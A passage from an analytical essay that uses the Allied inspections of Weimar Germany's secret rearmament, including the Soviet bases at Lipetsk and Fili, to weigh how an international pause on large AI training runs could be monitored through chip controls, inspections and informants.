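*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a cluster between two linked sites. The rule also applies when an owner changes the use of chips after buying them. The firm notes that the Bureau makes contestable claims about the legality of some earlier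 rentals, so providers who relied on the 2009 advice may still face some legal risk.

An H100 scores roughly 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. At the rate assumed above, that many chips would take about four years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but only about 15 days to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. GPT-4's training run used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The rule is therefore much too loose to enforce the draft treaty's ceiling, though it was not meant to.

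Two of the rule's ideas would still be useful in a pause. The first is a test of where a company's ultimate parent is based, which the company cannot avoid by registering a subsidiary in the host country. Neither Part V nor the draft treaty has such a test. The second is a duty on providers to check their customers and their customers' owners. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) already included a similar duty, requiring Chinese buyers of some licensed chips to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely.

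The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see in online shops and on social media. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs some of the largest. The same chips can train a language model, so a provider would have to know what its customer was running. The Allies had a similar problem with German civilian flying schools that quietly took army students.

The rule barely affects two of the four hypothetical cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) created an export control on the unpublished weights of some advanced models. The government never enforced it, and the November rule abolished it. A developer could now give such weights to a foreign affiliate without a licence under that control. The rule also does not stop researchers from changing employers.

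Congress has considered going further. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to check their location. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would add control over remote use to the export law. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* that lawmakers were trying in November to add several export control measures to the annual defence bill.

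### What a host state gains and risks

Malaysia is the clearest example of what a host country can gain. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Both American and Chinese companies are building there, and Wen thinks South-east Asia is attractive partly because it is willing to do business with both sides.

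The Soviet Union was more interested in German technology and military training than in money. A country that hosted forbidden AI training could ask for both money and technology, perhaps including a copy of the finished model. It might also be able to take a copy without asking, since the machines would be on its soil and local technicians would probably maintain them.

Hosting has drawbacks for the host country even when it is legal. Satariano and Wu (2026), in *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, describe how data centres strain local resources in Malaysia. A host also depends on foreign governments' decisions. After the November rule, Mustaffa writes, investors and lenders began to reassess their risks, and projects that rely on Chinese customers looked the most exposed.

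Under the rule, host governments that tolerate evasion may also face import restrictions, stricter chip licensing and a lower standing in the US export control system. Washington may also blacklist individual companies. *The US-China AI chip war*, an opinion article in Eco-Business, describes the dilemma for South-east Asian governments, which must decide how closely to align with the US or China and also prevent illegal diversion of chips.

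Openly hosting forbidden training would probably be a bad bargain for a country like Malaysia, because it would risk a legal data centre business worth far more than any single secret customer is likely to pay. The Soviet Union had much less to lose in 1922, when it was poor and isolated and the Allies were already hostile to it. A country already under heavy sanctions today would be in a similar position, but it would find it harder to get chips.

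### The supplier's hold over chips

No outside power could have closed Lipetsk by withholding supplies. The Fokkers had British engines, and Britain could have refused to repair them if it had known where the planes were flying. But several countries made aircraft engines, so the Germans could have bought others.

Advanced AI chips come from far fewer companies than the nuclear goods that exporting countries control. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) notes that each of those nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. He proposes that countries be allowed to import the best chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of large training runs. A country that refused to join such a scheme would have trouble building a large cluster.

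Nvidia has recently shown how quickly a supplier can act. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company had set a 51% non-Chinese quota for its cloud partners abroad even before the November rule. Less than two weeks after the rule took effect, Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* reported that Nvidia had told partners in South-east Asia of a temporary halt in shipments.

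This kind of pressure works best on a host that still wants more chips. Chips already installed keep working, and a host with 6,000 of them could complete dozens of runs above the draft treaty's ceiling before they wore out. A host could also turn to smugglers or to Chinese chips, which are weaker but improving. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) favours an eventual halt and wants governments to enforce it with chip controls, but lists how to do this among its open research questions.

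Most of the leverage also belongs to the United States, which is home to many of the developers a pause would have to restrain. Under the November rule, an American company can build a cluster in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian buyer would need. The United States government would have to close that exemption for a pause to work, and American developers would have a strong reason to lobby against the change.

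## What the inspectors could not reach

Between September 1919 and January 1927 the Control Commission carried out 33,381 inspections in Germany. Its officers oversaw the destruction of most of the old army's surplus weapons and found many that Germans had hidden, but they never saw Lipetsk or Fili.

An inspection gap is a place, period or kind of activity that a limit covers but inspectors cannot examine. The Soviet Union was such a place for the Allies. Long periods also passed without inspections, and the inspectors had no good way to judge some goods and spending. German officials widened these gaps by obstructing visits, and much of the public sympathised with the officials.

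### The Control Commission at work

The Commission was based in Berlin and had three sections, which dealt with manpower, armaments and fortifications. General Nollet, the French officer who led it, counted 337 officers and some 700 enlisted men, according to Burns and Urquidi. General Morgan, a British officer in the manpower section, thought this staff far too small. TribLive's *What arms inspections wrought* reports that 7,000 factories were under supervision. Even if the officers had inspected only factories, 33,381 inspections in seven years would average fewer than five per factory.

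Germany first had to report where it kept its weapons and which factories made them. The officers checked these reports, chose collection points for the surplus and watched Germans destroy it. They also decided which arms factories could stay open. Eight officers stayed permanently in Essen, the home of the arms maker Krupp. The German government objected that Article 205 allowed frequent visits but not a permanent presence, and Marshal Foch overruled it. Germany also had to pay for this work, which had cost more than 38 million gold marks by 1924.

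By the spring of 1922, according to figures Tanner takes from *The New York Times*, Germany had destroyed nearly 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft. The inspectors also found 600 gun barrels hidden at a plant in Saxony, apparently behind secret walls. The air inspectors caught four factories that had built or were building 57 civilian aircraft without permission.

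### The general inspection of 1924–25

The occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 almost stopped inspections. When Germany began to cooperate again, the Allies insisted on a general inspection to find out how far it had disarmed, which ran from 8 September 1924 to 25 January 1925.

Burns and Urquidi give almost 800 visits for the first six weeks, and Tanner gives a total of more than 2,000. At the early pace the inspectors would have made roughly 2,600 visits in the full 20 weeks, so Tanner's total is plausible if they slowed down a little over the winter.

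In early January 1925 the Allies published a preliminary list of six faults. Germany had revived the General Staff under another name and was training short-term recruits. It had not converted many of its arms factories, surrendered all its surplus weapons, made its police less military or passed the necessary laws. The final report in June had thirteen headings and several dozen specific charges. *Arms in Germany* (Auckland Star, 1925), a Reuters dispatch, adds that the Commission accused the Germans of obstruction and of concealing military training for young people.

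Tanner reports that Germany had nevertheless complied in 95% of cases. That figure covers only the terms the inspectors checked, in places they could enter, and none of the thirteen headings dealt with arms work in another country. By the end of 1924, Junkers had delivered 73 aircraft from Fili, and work on the base at Lipetsk had begun.

### Work outside Germany

Article 205 gave the inspectors no access beyond the German border, but they sometimes saw military goods before they left the country. In July 1920, during the Soviet war with Poland, they asked the German government to stop a train carrying 100 cannon and 10,000 guns to Russia, which Germany had taken from interned Bolshevik soldiers. The government ignored them. The same year, the naval inspectors found a German firm making conning towers for submarines, supposedly for a Dutch customer. German officials refused to show them the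 drawings or stop the work.

A border can limit what inspectors find. Suppose each visit has a 10% chance of finding a hidden store of weapons in Germany. The chance that 20 visits all miss it is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%, so the inspectors find it 88% of the time. If half of the forbidden work is abroad, where they cannot go, the chance of finding any given item falls to 44%.

| Visits | Chance of finding an item if all the work is in Germany | Chance if half the work is abroad |
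|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 20% |
| 20 | 88% | 44% |
| 40 | 99% | 49% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | Just under 50% |

More visits in Germany cannot raise the last column above 50%. To exceed that, the inspectors would need access abroad, or evidence in Germany of what was happening abroad. The calculation assumes that visits are independent, which overstates the inspectors' chances when the people hiding the weapons learn from earlier visits.

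Burns and Urquidi take a more favourable view of the inspectors. From research in captured German files, they conclude that no important evasion went undetected between 1923 and 1927. Yet they list the military collaboration with the Soviet Union among the operations the inspectors failed to uncover. Both can be true only if the Soviet work was unimportant or did not evade the treaty's terms. They regard private arms production abroad as arguably legal, but it is hard to say the same of a flying school under army command. They also admit that treaty violators may not leave documents for historians to find.

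### Periods without inspections

Tanner counts 39½ months of inspections. More than 88 months passed between the first visit and the last, so the Commission inspected for less than half of that time.

Inspection also started late. The visits of September 1919 were trials that Germany had asked for, and the treaty took effect only in January 1920. By then the German army had largely demobilised without Allied supervision, and hundreds of thousands of weapons had passed to civilians. Germany said it had already destroyed a great deal of material. The inspectors had made no baseline count (a record of what exists when a limit begins), so they could count what Germany surrendered but could not tell how much was missing. In September 1922 the Allies were still asking how large Germany's stocks had been at the end of the war.

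Inspectors who start without a baseline will find it very hard to reconstruct one later. *Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) describes an experiment at a factory in the American Midwest, part of a Columbia University study of whether inspectors could enforce a disarmament treaty. Two researchers tried to work out the factory's past output from records that plants routinely keep, such as electricity or water use. Their margin of error was too large to check a declared stock of weapons. If managers had regularly diverted a fixed share of output to a secret store, the method would probably have missed it. Melman also asked three teams of technically trained people to plan ways of cheating. One team concluded that the best chance was to hide weapons before inspections were fully in place, and Melman agreed.

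The second long gap came with the Ruhr occupation. Germany refused to deal with French and Belgian officers, and the British soon declined to inspect without them. Inspectors made three visits in 1923 and a few more in January 1924, then none until September. During these 20 months the German army ordered its 100 Fokker fighters and began building at Lipetsk.

The Allies also slowed their own work in 1923 by changing the Commission's voting rule. Until then a majority could decide, and French officers held four of the nine votes. The new rule required every country to agree, which gave the British a veto. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues has a similar rule for challenge inspections.

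After the general inspection, the Commission did mostly clerical work for two years. It closed on 31 January 1927, after a political settlement that left some known violations unresolved. That spring, Germany allowed Allied experts to check that it had demolished 28 fortification works on its eastern border. Otherwise Germany supervised itself, although Part V remained in force until Hitler repudiated its military and air clauses in March 1935. The limits applied without regular inspections for more than eight years, longer than the inspections had lasted.

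The evidence for a surge in rearmament after 1927 is weak. Burns and Urquidi cite the historian Berenice Carroll, who studied the army's mobilisation plans and found no significant rise in the general level of rearmament before 1933. Carroll pointed to other restraints, including German law, foreign intelligence services and the many Germans who approved of disarmament.

Some secret work did grow after the inspectors left. The gas site at Tomka and the tank school at Kama opened, and the navy roughly tripled its secret spending between 1928 and 1933. This doesn't really contradict Carroll, because a tank school with 30 graduates could hardly change the readiness of the whole army. The inspectors' departure may not have made much difference to Tomka and Kama, since inspectors could not have visited sites in the Soviet Union.

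### Dual-use goods and military spending

The treaty required Germany to surrender its "war material" but did not define the term. General Morgan complained that nobody could say whether it included a field kitchen, an ambulance or a lorry. It was also unclear whether the term covered an ingot of gun steel that had not yet been bored into a barrel. These goods were dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. Nitrogen compounds could be made into fertiliser or explosives. General Bingham, who led the armaments section, found that factories made sporting and military rifles with practically the same machines.

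The officers had to decide case by case. The two sides were still arguing over exports of goods such as ships' boilers and optical instruments during the final negotiations over the Commission's withdrawal, but they settled the dispute before the Commission closed. The Soviet gas plant, which was making fertiliser by 1925, would have posed the same problem if inspectors had been able to visit it.

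The inspectors had even less control over military spending, because the treaty set no limit on it. The treaty limited the weight of an armoured ship to 10,000 tons but not its cost, so the German navy could spend more to make its ships faster and more powerful. It did this with the "pocket battleship", which carried unusually heavy guns for its size. A ceiling on training compute has the same weakness, because it does not limit spending on better methods and data.

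Auditing the army's accounts might have helped, though Melman considered budgets an unreliable check on their own because a government can disguise what it spends money on. The German army did this with its blue budget. But a strange entry in the accounts is a useful clue if inspectors can follow it up by visiting a site or questioning people. Auditors also had a great advantage over officers who searched factories, because much of the money for Russia passed through companies and banks in Berlin, where an audit could have turned up evidence of work abroad. Such an audit is one of the few ways to exceed the 50% ceiling in the calculation above.

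### Obstruction and public sympathy

German liaison officers were supposed to accompany and help the inspectors. According to Burns and Urquidi, some said they had no authority to answer questions, and some delayed visits by warning that the inspectors might be harmed. Others failed to appear, which gave the officer in charge of a barracks or factory an excuse to keep the inspectors out. In January 1921 the naval inspectors reported that obstruction had almost stopped the destruction of weapons.

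TribLive reports that liaison officers also warned sites before inspections, and that Germans secretly moved arms from one depot to another. Suppose such warnings cut the chance of finding a store from 10% a visit to 2%. Twenty visits would find it only 33% of the time instead of 88%, and inspectors would need about 104 visits to get back to 88%. A larger staff or surprise visits can make up for the warnings, but neither would help with a store in another country.

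Violence was rare. In autumn 1922, crowds in the Bavarian towns of Ingolstadt and Passau stoned Allied vehicles, but General Bingham called these incidents exceptional and thought the work as a whole had gone smoothly. The general inspection also had few serious incidents, although the inspectors met passive resistance in the Reichswehr ministry and among nationalist associations.

The statistician Emil Gumbel wrote a chapter on Weimar Germany for Melman's book. RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018), which appears to reprint the chapter's opening without naming Gumbel, attributes the secret rearmament above all to the powers of government. The government could use them this way because many Germans supported the evasion. They resented limits that applied only to the defeated side, and inflation had made them poor. Rearmament also needed workable methods of concealment and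 a group determined to carry it out, which Gumbel found in parts of the armed forces and among their nationalist supporters.

Gumbel's argument explains why inspectors could expect little help from factory managers or town mayors. But support for the secret rearmament was far from universal. Social Democrats denounced the army's Russian dealings in parliament, and many Germans were willing to inform on their neighbours.

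### Informers and "inspection by the people"

The Commission paid Germans whose tips led it to hidden weapons. An informer could receive up to 2.5% of the value of the find, capped at 10,000 marks. The money came from funds that the German government had to advance for the inspectors' allowances.

Tanner repeats the Commission's claim that 20 million denunciations gave it an almost perfect information system. The number can hardly be right, because Germany had only about 60 million inhabitants. Inflation may also have made the rewards much less attractive. At the exchange rate of the army's first payment to Junkers in March 1922, 10,000 marks was worth about $30.

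The reward scheme was of little use against work abroad. A clerk who knew about Lipetsk could not have led the inspectors to any aircraft there, and so could not have earned a reward.

Melman's book proposed a much more ambitious system called "inspection by the people". Everyone in a participating country would be legally required to report forbidden weapons to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would use radio, television and newspapers to explain what to look for. People could report by post, and the inspectors would keep mailing themselves test letters to see whether anyone was opening or stopping them. The inspectors would also protect informants and, if necessary, help them leave the country.

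The idea relies on a large secret project needing many people. Melman estimated that 200 to 400 long-range missiles would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years, and a single defector could reveal the project. Ordinary inspection on this scale would also take far more staff than the Allies had in Germany. Melman's estimates for inspecting the United States add up to 15,000 to 31,000 field staff, though they cover a much larger country and include nuclear plants.

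Lipetsk was a smaller project, but nearly 1,000 Germans lived there at one time or another. If each of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would have been 63%. The real chance was probably lower, since the army picked people it trusted. The border matters much less here, because most of them came home.

To find out whether people would cooperate, the sociologist William Evan had pollsters ask in six countries in March 1958:

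| Country | Would make reporting a duty | Would personally report secret weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 80% | 83% |
| United States | 73% | 80% |
| West Germany | 86% | 73% |
| France | 74% | 63% |
| India | 71% | 63% |
| Great Britain | 54% | 50% |

Melman thought that even half the support these polls found would be enough, and that such support could have frustrated Weimar Germany's secret rearmament. I am more cautious about the Weimar claim, because the pollsters asked about atomic bombs and missiles under a treaty that would bind every country equally, whereas Germans in the 1920s were living under limits imposed by their former enemies.

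Melman also recognised that the system would work badly where people could not safely criticise their government, and gave the Soviet Union as the main example. It would therefore have depended on Germans who had returned from Lipetsk, not on the Russians who worked there. Similarly, under a training pause, a developer's employees at home would be more likely to become whistleblowers than those in a repressive host state.

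### How long to monitor an AI pause

The Versailles limits had no end date, but the inspections ended after seven years. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a pause on AI should end. The July paper assumes that members would cap training compute, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and later raise the cap in steps. Finke calls a condition for raising it a "relaxation condition". Finke's survey of earlier treaties does not include Versailles. None of the treaties it covers set conditions for ending the limits once they had achieved their purpose. They mainly set out how a country could leave.

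Finke recommends an initial five-year pause. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the pause, which would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe damage to society and AI systems that escape human control. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the pause by two years or end it. A member could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose this notice period partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months.

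The German case suggests that monitoring should last at least as long as the ceiling. It would need to begin with a count of existing chips, before owners had time to hide any, and continue through the five years and any extension. It would also need to continue if the ceiling were raised, because developers could still exceed the new one. If a member gave notice to withdraw, inspectors would need to stay for the full four-month notice period.

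Interruptions in inspections would also be more dangerous than they were in the 1920s. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips, at the rate assumed earlier, could complete about 500 training runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in 20 months, the length of the interruption during the Ruhr crisis.

Finke points out that if a pause has a fixed end date, developers who expect it to lapse could spend its last months preparing to train much larger models. Monitoring should therefore be at least as strict at the end as at the beginning, unlike in Germany, where the Allies did little inspecting in their last two years.

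A good argument against long inspections is the resentment they cause, which Tanner believes eventually outweighed any gain in security in Germany. A pause that applied to all its members and came up for review after five years should cause less resentment than Versailles did. Even so, a member with a good record might ask for the inspectors to leave early, as Germany did. The agreement could prevent this by allowing members to end the inspections only if they also lifted the ceiling.

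## What outsiders knew and what they did

On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported that the German army was secretly working with the Soviet Union. The Control Commission still had its office in Berlin, but eight days later the Allies agreed to close it. The bases in the Soviet Union stayed open until 1933.

Ignorance can therefore be only part of the explanation. Outsiders can know about a secret programme to different degrees. A suspicion only gives them a reason to look. Evidence is something they can check, such as a name, a place or a payment. It becomes public proof when someone publishes it and the accused has to answer it. The last step is a response, meaning an action that leaves the accused worse off. Outsiders got as far as public proof of the aircraft factory at Fili, but they seem hardly to have got past suspicion of the flying school at Lipetsk while the inspectors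 were in Germany.

### Suspicion and evidence before December 1926

Outsiders suspected German military dealings with Russia early on, because of the trainload of guns for Russia in 1920 and the supposed military annex to the Rapallo treaty in 1922. The claim about the annex probably helped the Germans, because they could truthfully deny it. Burns and Urquidi write that the Allies remained unaware of the real dealings of 1920 to 1922.

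British officials worried a good deal about Germany training military pilots, but they looked for the training inside Germany. *Anglo-German Relations from Locarno to the Termination of the Inter-Allied Military Control* (Treidler, 1973) follows the aviation talks of winter 1925–26 through British and German documents. In December 1925 the British wanted a guarantee that German flying clubs would not train military pilots. The Germans agreed, but the British pressed the point again, and their negotiator privately told his German counterpart that he found this embarrassing.

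In January the British government went further and asked Germany to forbid army officers to learn to fly, even as a sport. Gustav Stresemann, the German foreign minister, thought this as impossible as forbidding them to drive cars or race horses. The two sides signed an air agreement in May 1926 that met the British demands. The same year, serving German officers began fighter training at Lipetsk.

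The first solid evidence was Hugo Junkers's account of the Fili affair. Copies had been going round Berlin since May 1926, and opposition politicians had the story in writing for five months before any newspaper printed it. *Seeckt's Red Reichswehr*, an article that German communists opposed to Moscow published that December, even claims that the document had been available for nine months. (*Seeckt's Red Reichswehr* exaggerates slightly, if the dates on the surviving copies are right.)

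Some Germans may have known for much longer. *Russia and the Reichswehr*, a similar polemic from early 1927, quotes the metalworkers' newspaper as regretting only that the Social Democrats had not spoken out a few years earlier.

The Social Democrats were in an awkward position because they sat outside the government, but Chancellor Wilhelm Marx's minority cabinet needed their tolerance. At first they raised the army's conduct in private. Vorwärts' *Die Militärkontrolle überlebt* (1926), the front page of the party's newspaper for the evening of 6 December, mentions a meeting at the Foreign Office on 1 December between Social Democrats, Marx, Stresemann and the defence minister, Otto Gessler. The meeting was apparently unpleasant for Gessler. The *Manchester Guardian* published the story two days after the meeting.

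### The disclosure of December 1926

Frederick Voigt, the *Guardian*'s Berlin correspondent, wrote the reports. Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024) reprints an account of them from a recent history by Frank McDonough. The first report described the Junkers agreement, plans for factories in the Soviet Union to make poison gas for both countries, and a Soviet ship that had sunk in the Baltic with munitions for Germany. The second followed on 6 December and gave details of the Junkers works near Moscow and of German officers who travelled to Russia on false passports.

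Historians disagree about who gave Voigt the story. War on the Rocks traces it to Hugo Junkers, who leaked his account to members of the Reichstag, while Tanner says the Social Democrats leaked it to the newspaper. These are probably two stages of the same leak. But Junkers built aircraft, and his account does not explain how Voigt knew about the shell shipments. Dockworkers in Stettin had seen freighters unload Russian artillery shells for the German army and had taken extra pay to keep quiet. According to Far Outliers, the Social Democrats learned of this too.

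The German Communists denied everything, and their newspaper, *Rote Fahne*, called the report a manoeuvre by British imperialists. *Vorwärts* answered that the *Guardian* was an anti-imperialist paper with no prejudice against Bolshevism, and added that the Soviet secret police had supervised the loading at Leningrad behind a tight cordon. It also explained that the story hurt the Communists so much because a worker who went into a street battle cheering for Soviet Russia might now be shot with a Russian bullet.

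On 17 December the Communist Wilhelm Pieck told the Prussian parliament that the munitions had come from Sweden and Finland, not Russia (Otago Daily Times' *German Politics* (1926)). But Tanner writes that the Soviet side confirmed the allegations. He may mean a limited admission about the Junkers factory, which Moscow could present as an ordinary business concession. Otherwise, the contemporary reports from Berlin record denials.

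Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, raised the matter in the Reichstag on 16 December, where his membership protected him from prosecution. According to *German Politics*, a press cable sent from Berlin that day, he accused the government of allowing secret cooperation between the army and Russia, notably the manufacture of German war material on Soviet soil. Members shouted "traitor", and the Nationalists walked out.

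Much of the anger was directed at Scheidemann. *Einhellige Empörung über die Sozialdemokraten*, a report in a newspaper hostile to his party, claimed that he had outraged the whole house from left to right. He had more support abroad. *Brüsseler Echo der Scheidemann Rede* quotes the Belgian newspaper *Peuple*, which congratulated the Social Democrats and said Germany now had to decide whether soldiers or civilians would govern it.

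Cables differ on how Marx replied. *Crisis in Reichstag* reports that he denied the allegations and warned against a political crisis while important international questions were unsettled. In the Hawera Star's *Secret Arming* (1926), he declined to answer in detail, saying that the events were in the past and the government had not had time to investigate them. This reply was clever and partly true, since the gas plant had failed and Junkers was leaving Fili. But Lipetsk was still operating, and the disclosures, as Far Outliers describes them, were about factories and cargoes.

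In the same debate, Joseph Wirth defended the policy of securing the Polish frontier. As chancellor, he had reportedly given Seeckt money for the Russian ventures.

### The order of events

The Reichstag passed a motion of no confidence on 17 December by 249 votes to 171. Far Outliers dates the cabinet's resignation to the next day, but the *Hawera Star*, a New Zealand newspaper, received news of it at 9.55 a.m. on 18 December, when it was still late evening on the 17th in Berlin.

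The scandal was only one cause of the government's fall, although War on the Rocks treats it as the cause. In early December Ernst Scholz, who led the German People's Party in the Reichstag, had called for the non-socialist parties to work together. The Social Democrats concluded that their cooperation with the cabinet was over, and Weimarer Republik e.V.'s *December 1926* gives this as the reason for their motion. The Nationalists voted for the motion because they wanted to join the next government, and they did. Marx led it again and Gessler remained defence minister. The new cabinet was friendlier to the army than the one the Social Democrats had brought down over it.

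The League of Nations Council was meanwhile meeting in Geneva, where Stresemann was negotiating with his French and British counterparts, Aristide Briand and Austen Chamberlain. In late November Chamberlain had told the House of Commons that "a certain number of points" on German disarmament were still outstanding (Hansard (1926)). The dates fit together as follows:

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
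| 24 November 1926 | Chamberlain tells the Commons that some points are outstanding | Hansard |
| 1 December | Social Democrats meet Marx, Stresemann and Gessler | Vorwärts |
| 3 December | The *Guardian* prints its first report | War on the Rocks |
| 5 December | *Vorwärts* reproduces the report in Germany | Vorwärts |
| 6 December | The *Guardian* prints its second report | Far Outliers |
| 6 December | The League Council opens its meeting in Geneva | Treidler |
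| 9 December | Allied ambassadors report agreement on most remaining disputes | Burns and Urquidi |
| 10 December | Stresemann and Briand receive the Nobel Peace Prize | Weimarer Republik e.V. |
| 11 December | The Allies agree to withdraw the Control Commission | Treidler |
| 16 December | Scheidemann speaks in the Reichstag | *German Politics* |
| 17 December | The cabinet loses the vote and resigns | Hawera Star |
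| 31 January 1927 | The Control Commission closes | Burns and Urquidi |

McDonough dates the first *Vorwärts* article to 9 December, but the paper's 6 December edition refers to the report it had carried the day before.

The Allies therefore took their decision after both *Guardian* reports and before Scheidemann's speech. Chamberlain can hardly have missed a story about German rearmament in a leading British newspaper. But when the ambassadors listed the unsettled questions on 9 December, they named only the fortifications on Germany's eastern border and a law on arms exports. The Allies had another 46 days after the speech to change their minds but did not, even though the Commission wrote in its final report, quoted in War on the Rocks, that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming".

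### What happened at the bases

On 20 December a newspaper correspondent in Berlin wrote that people generally recognised that "attempts at secret arming must in future fail" (*German Political Crisis*). That month the German and Soviet armies agreed to set up the tank school at Kama.

The scandal hurt the industrial side of the programme, but the bases under direct army control grew. War on the Rocks dates the great expansion of Lipetsk to 1927, and Tomka and Kama opened after that.

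More proof came out in October 1928, when Franz Künstler, a Social Democratic member of the Reichstag, gave *Vorwärts* details of the arrangements of 1922–23, according to a cable in *The Times* (*Germany and the Soviet*). On 12 October he published a secret letter from Seeckt to the director of Junkers (*A Secret Deal*). These documents were much harder to dismiss than a foreign correspondent's report, but they again concerned the aircraft factory, which had changed hands by then.

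Künstler's own party, the Social Democrats, led the government at the time under Hermann Müller, who was chancellor from 1928 to 1930. *Pravda* called Müller's cabinet the most hostile to the Soviet Union since Rapallo, according to *Das Kabinett Hermann Müller II und die Krise der deutsch-sowjetischen Beziehungen*. Kama still opened while he was in office.

### What the intelligence services had

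Once the inspectors left, the Allies had to rely on military attachés, agents and the press. Burns and Urquidi judge that these sources were as effective as the Control Commission had been. They make a good case that this was true for events inside Germany.

Their best example is a survey of the German army that General Milne, the head of the British army, produced in January 1930. His staff noticed that the Reichswehr ministry's telephone directory listed a section called "Generalstab", or General Staff, which the official army list left out. They had photographs of an armoured motorcycle with a machine gun and knew that a Swedish firm was building armoured vehicles for Germany. Milne regarded the use of foreign firms as settled German policy and named Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Finland.

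The list of countries, as Burns and Urquidi give it, does not include the Soviet Union, where Lipetsk was about to start its sixth summer. Milne also had little reliable information about German tank production while the German army's ten prototypes were near Kazan.

By early 1932 the British government knew that German-Soviet military collaboration had survived the scandal. Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the military attaché in Berlin, drew largely on his own visits and conversations for his report on 1931. He wrote that the collaboration was continuing but that relations seemed less cordial than before. This was accurate, since the two sides had recently quarrelled over observer training. Burns and Urquidi do not indicate that he could name the bases.

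French officers under Marshal Foch worked through German newspapers and trade catalogues. They noticed that seaplanes had taken part in naval manoeuvres in September 1928, and that the aircraft maker Rohrbach was advertising military aircraft to be built in Copenhagen. In February 1929 they complained that dozens of German officers were serving in South American armies, and gave names and ranks.

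Foch's committee was willing to treat military work abroad as a violation. But the Germans in South America served under their own names, and many had become citizens there. None of the complaints that Burns and Urquidi describe from 1928 to 1930 concerns Lipetsk. The trainees there had left the army's lists and travelled under false identities, so they were hard to find through catalogues and newspapers.

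American attachés disagreed about German compliance. In 1927 the attaché in Berlin reported that Germany's new law on arms exports met all the Allies' demands. In 1930 his colleague in Paris wrote that the Germans would not carry out their agreements unless forced to. He listed hidden poison gas production and the diversion of public money to forbidden military projects among the reasons for French distrust. The diversion he described closely resembles the army's blue budget.

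Poland had more to fear from the collaboration than any other country, but it is unclear how much its intelligence service knew about the bases. Ian Johnson's article in War on the Rocks draws on Polish archives but cites no Polish report on Lipetsk. Observers in Germany also ran risks. In 1931 the authorities arrested a Polish journalist for spying on a veterans' rally at Breslau, and a court sent him to prison, even though the government maintained that the veterans' league had no military significance.

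### Did the Allies detect the Soviet work?

Tanner writes that secrecy made it impossible for the inspectors to find hard evidence of the German-Soviet cooperation. This seems to contradict Burns and Urquidi's claim that no important evasion went undetected between 1923 and 1927.

The sources disagree partly because they discuss different activities. Tanner discusses work with the Soviet Union, while Burns and Urquidi discuss breaches of the treaty as a whole. When Burns and Urquidi sum up how well the Allies did, they refer to illegal activity "in Germany". They include the Soviet collaboration among the things the inspectors missed, but in their account of 1920 to 1922, when it was mostly negotiations and planning.

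Burns and Urquidi also use a different standard of evidence from Tanner. They concede that the Commission did not know the details of many operations, so they count an evasion as detected if the inspectors knew of it in outline. Tanner wants hard evidence, though he accepts that the Allies had early indications of German-Soviet dealings. An officer who had heard rumours of a German aircraft works near Moscow would have detected it by Burns and Urquidi's standard but not by Tanner's.

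This removes much, but not all, of the contradiction. Fili was producing aircraft by 1924 and Lipetsk opened in 1925, so both fall within the years covered by Burns and Urquidi's claim. Fili passes their test only if a newspaper report counts as detection, and then by just eight weeks. In that case, Hugo Junkers would deserve the credit rather than the inspectors.

They offer no evidence that the Commission knew even the outline of what was happening at Lipetsk. Their claim is therefore sound only for Germany itself, where detection could still be slow. On 6 December, *Vorwärts* quoted a French commentator who pointed out that the Commission had taken six months to discover new fortifications at Königsberg, Glogau and Küstrin.

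Tanner overstates his case too. One of his explanations is that the army did not tell the politicians how far its cooperation with the Red Army went. But a study that Burns and Urquidi cite found that the leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew at least in general terms about the army's secret operations. Junkers's account was also in circulation for months before the scandal, so hard evidence was difficult but not impossible to get.

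### Why the Allies did not act

By the end of 1926 the Allied governments had put a great deal of effort into reconciliation with Germany. At Locarno in Switzerland, in October 1925, Germany, France and Belgium had agreed to respect their common borders, with Britain and Italy as guarantors. Germany joined the League of Nations in September 1926. General Morgan, who had served on the Control Commission, described the commission's withdrawal as a concession made to secure Locarno.

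The Locarno settlement also limited how France could respond. Treidler explains that before Locarno France could have answered a German attack on Poland by invading western Germany. Afterwards it had to wait for the League Council to name Germany as the aggressor. Running a flying school in Russia was far from the kind of act that would have led the Council to do so.

Britain and France had disagreed about sanctions since 1919. The French wanted to punish violations by occupying German territory. The British preferred diplomatic pressure and suspected the French of wanting to cripple Germany. They tended to believe the Germans were acting in good faith but could not carry out all the terms in time. Lord D'Abernon, the British ambassador in Berlin, insisted as early as 1922 that 95 or even 98% of the disarmament was complete and that clearing up the rest was "a wearisome business".

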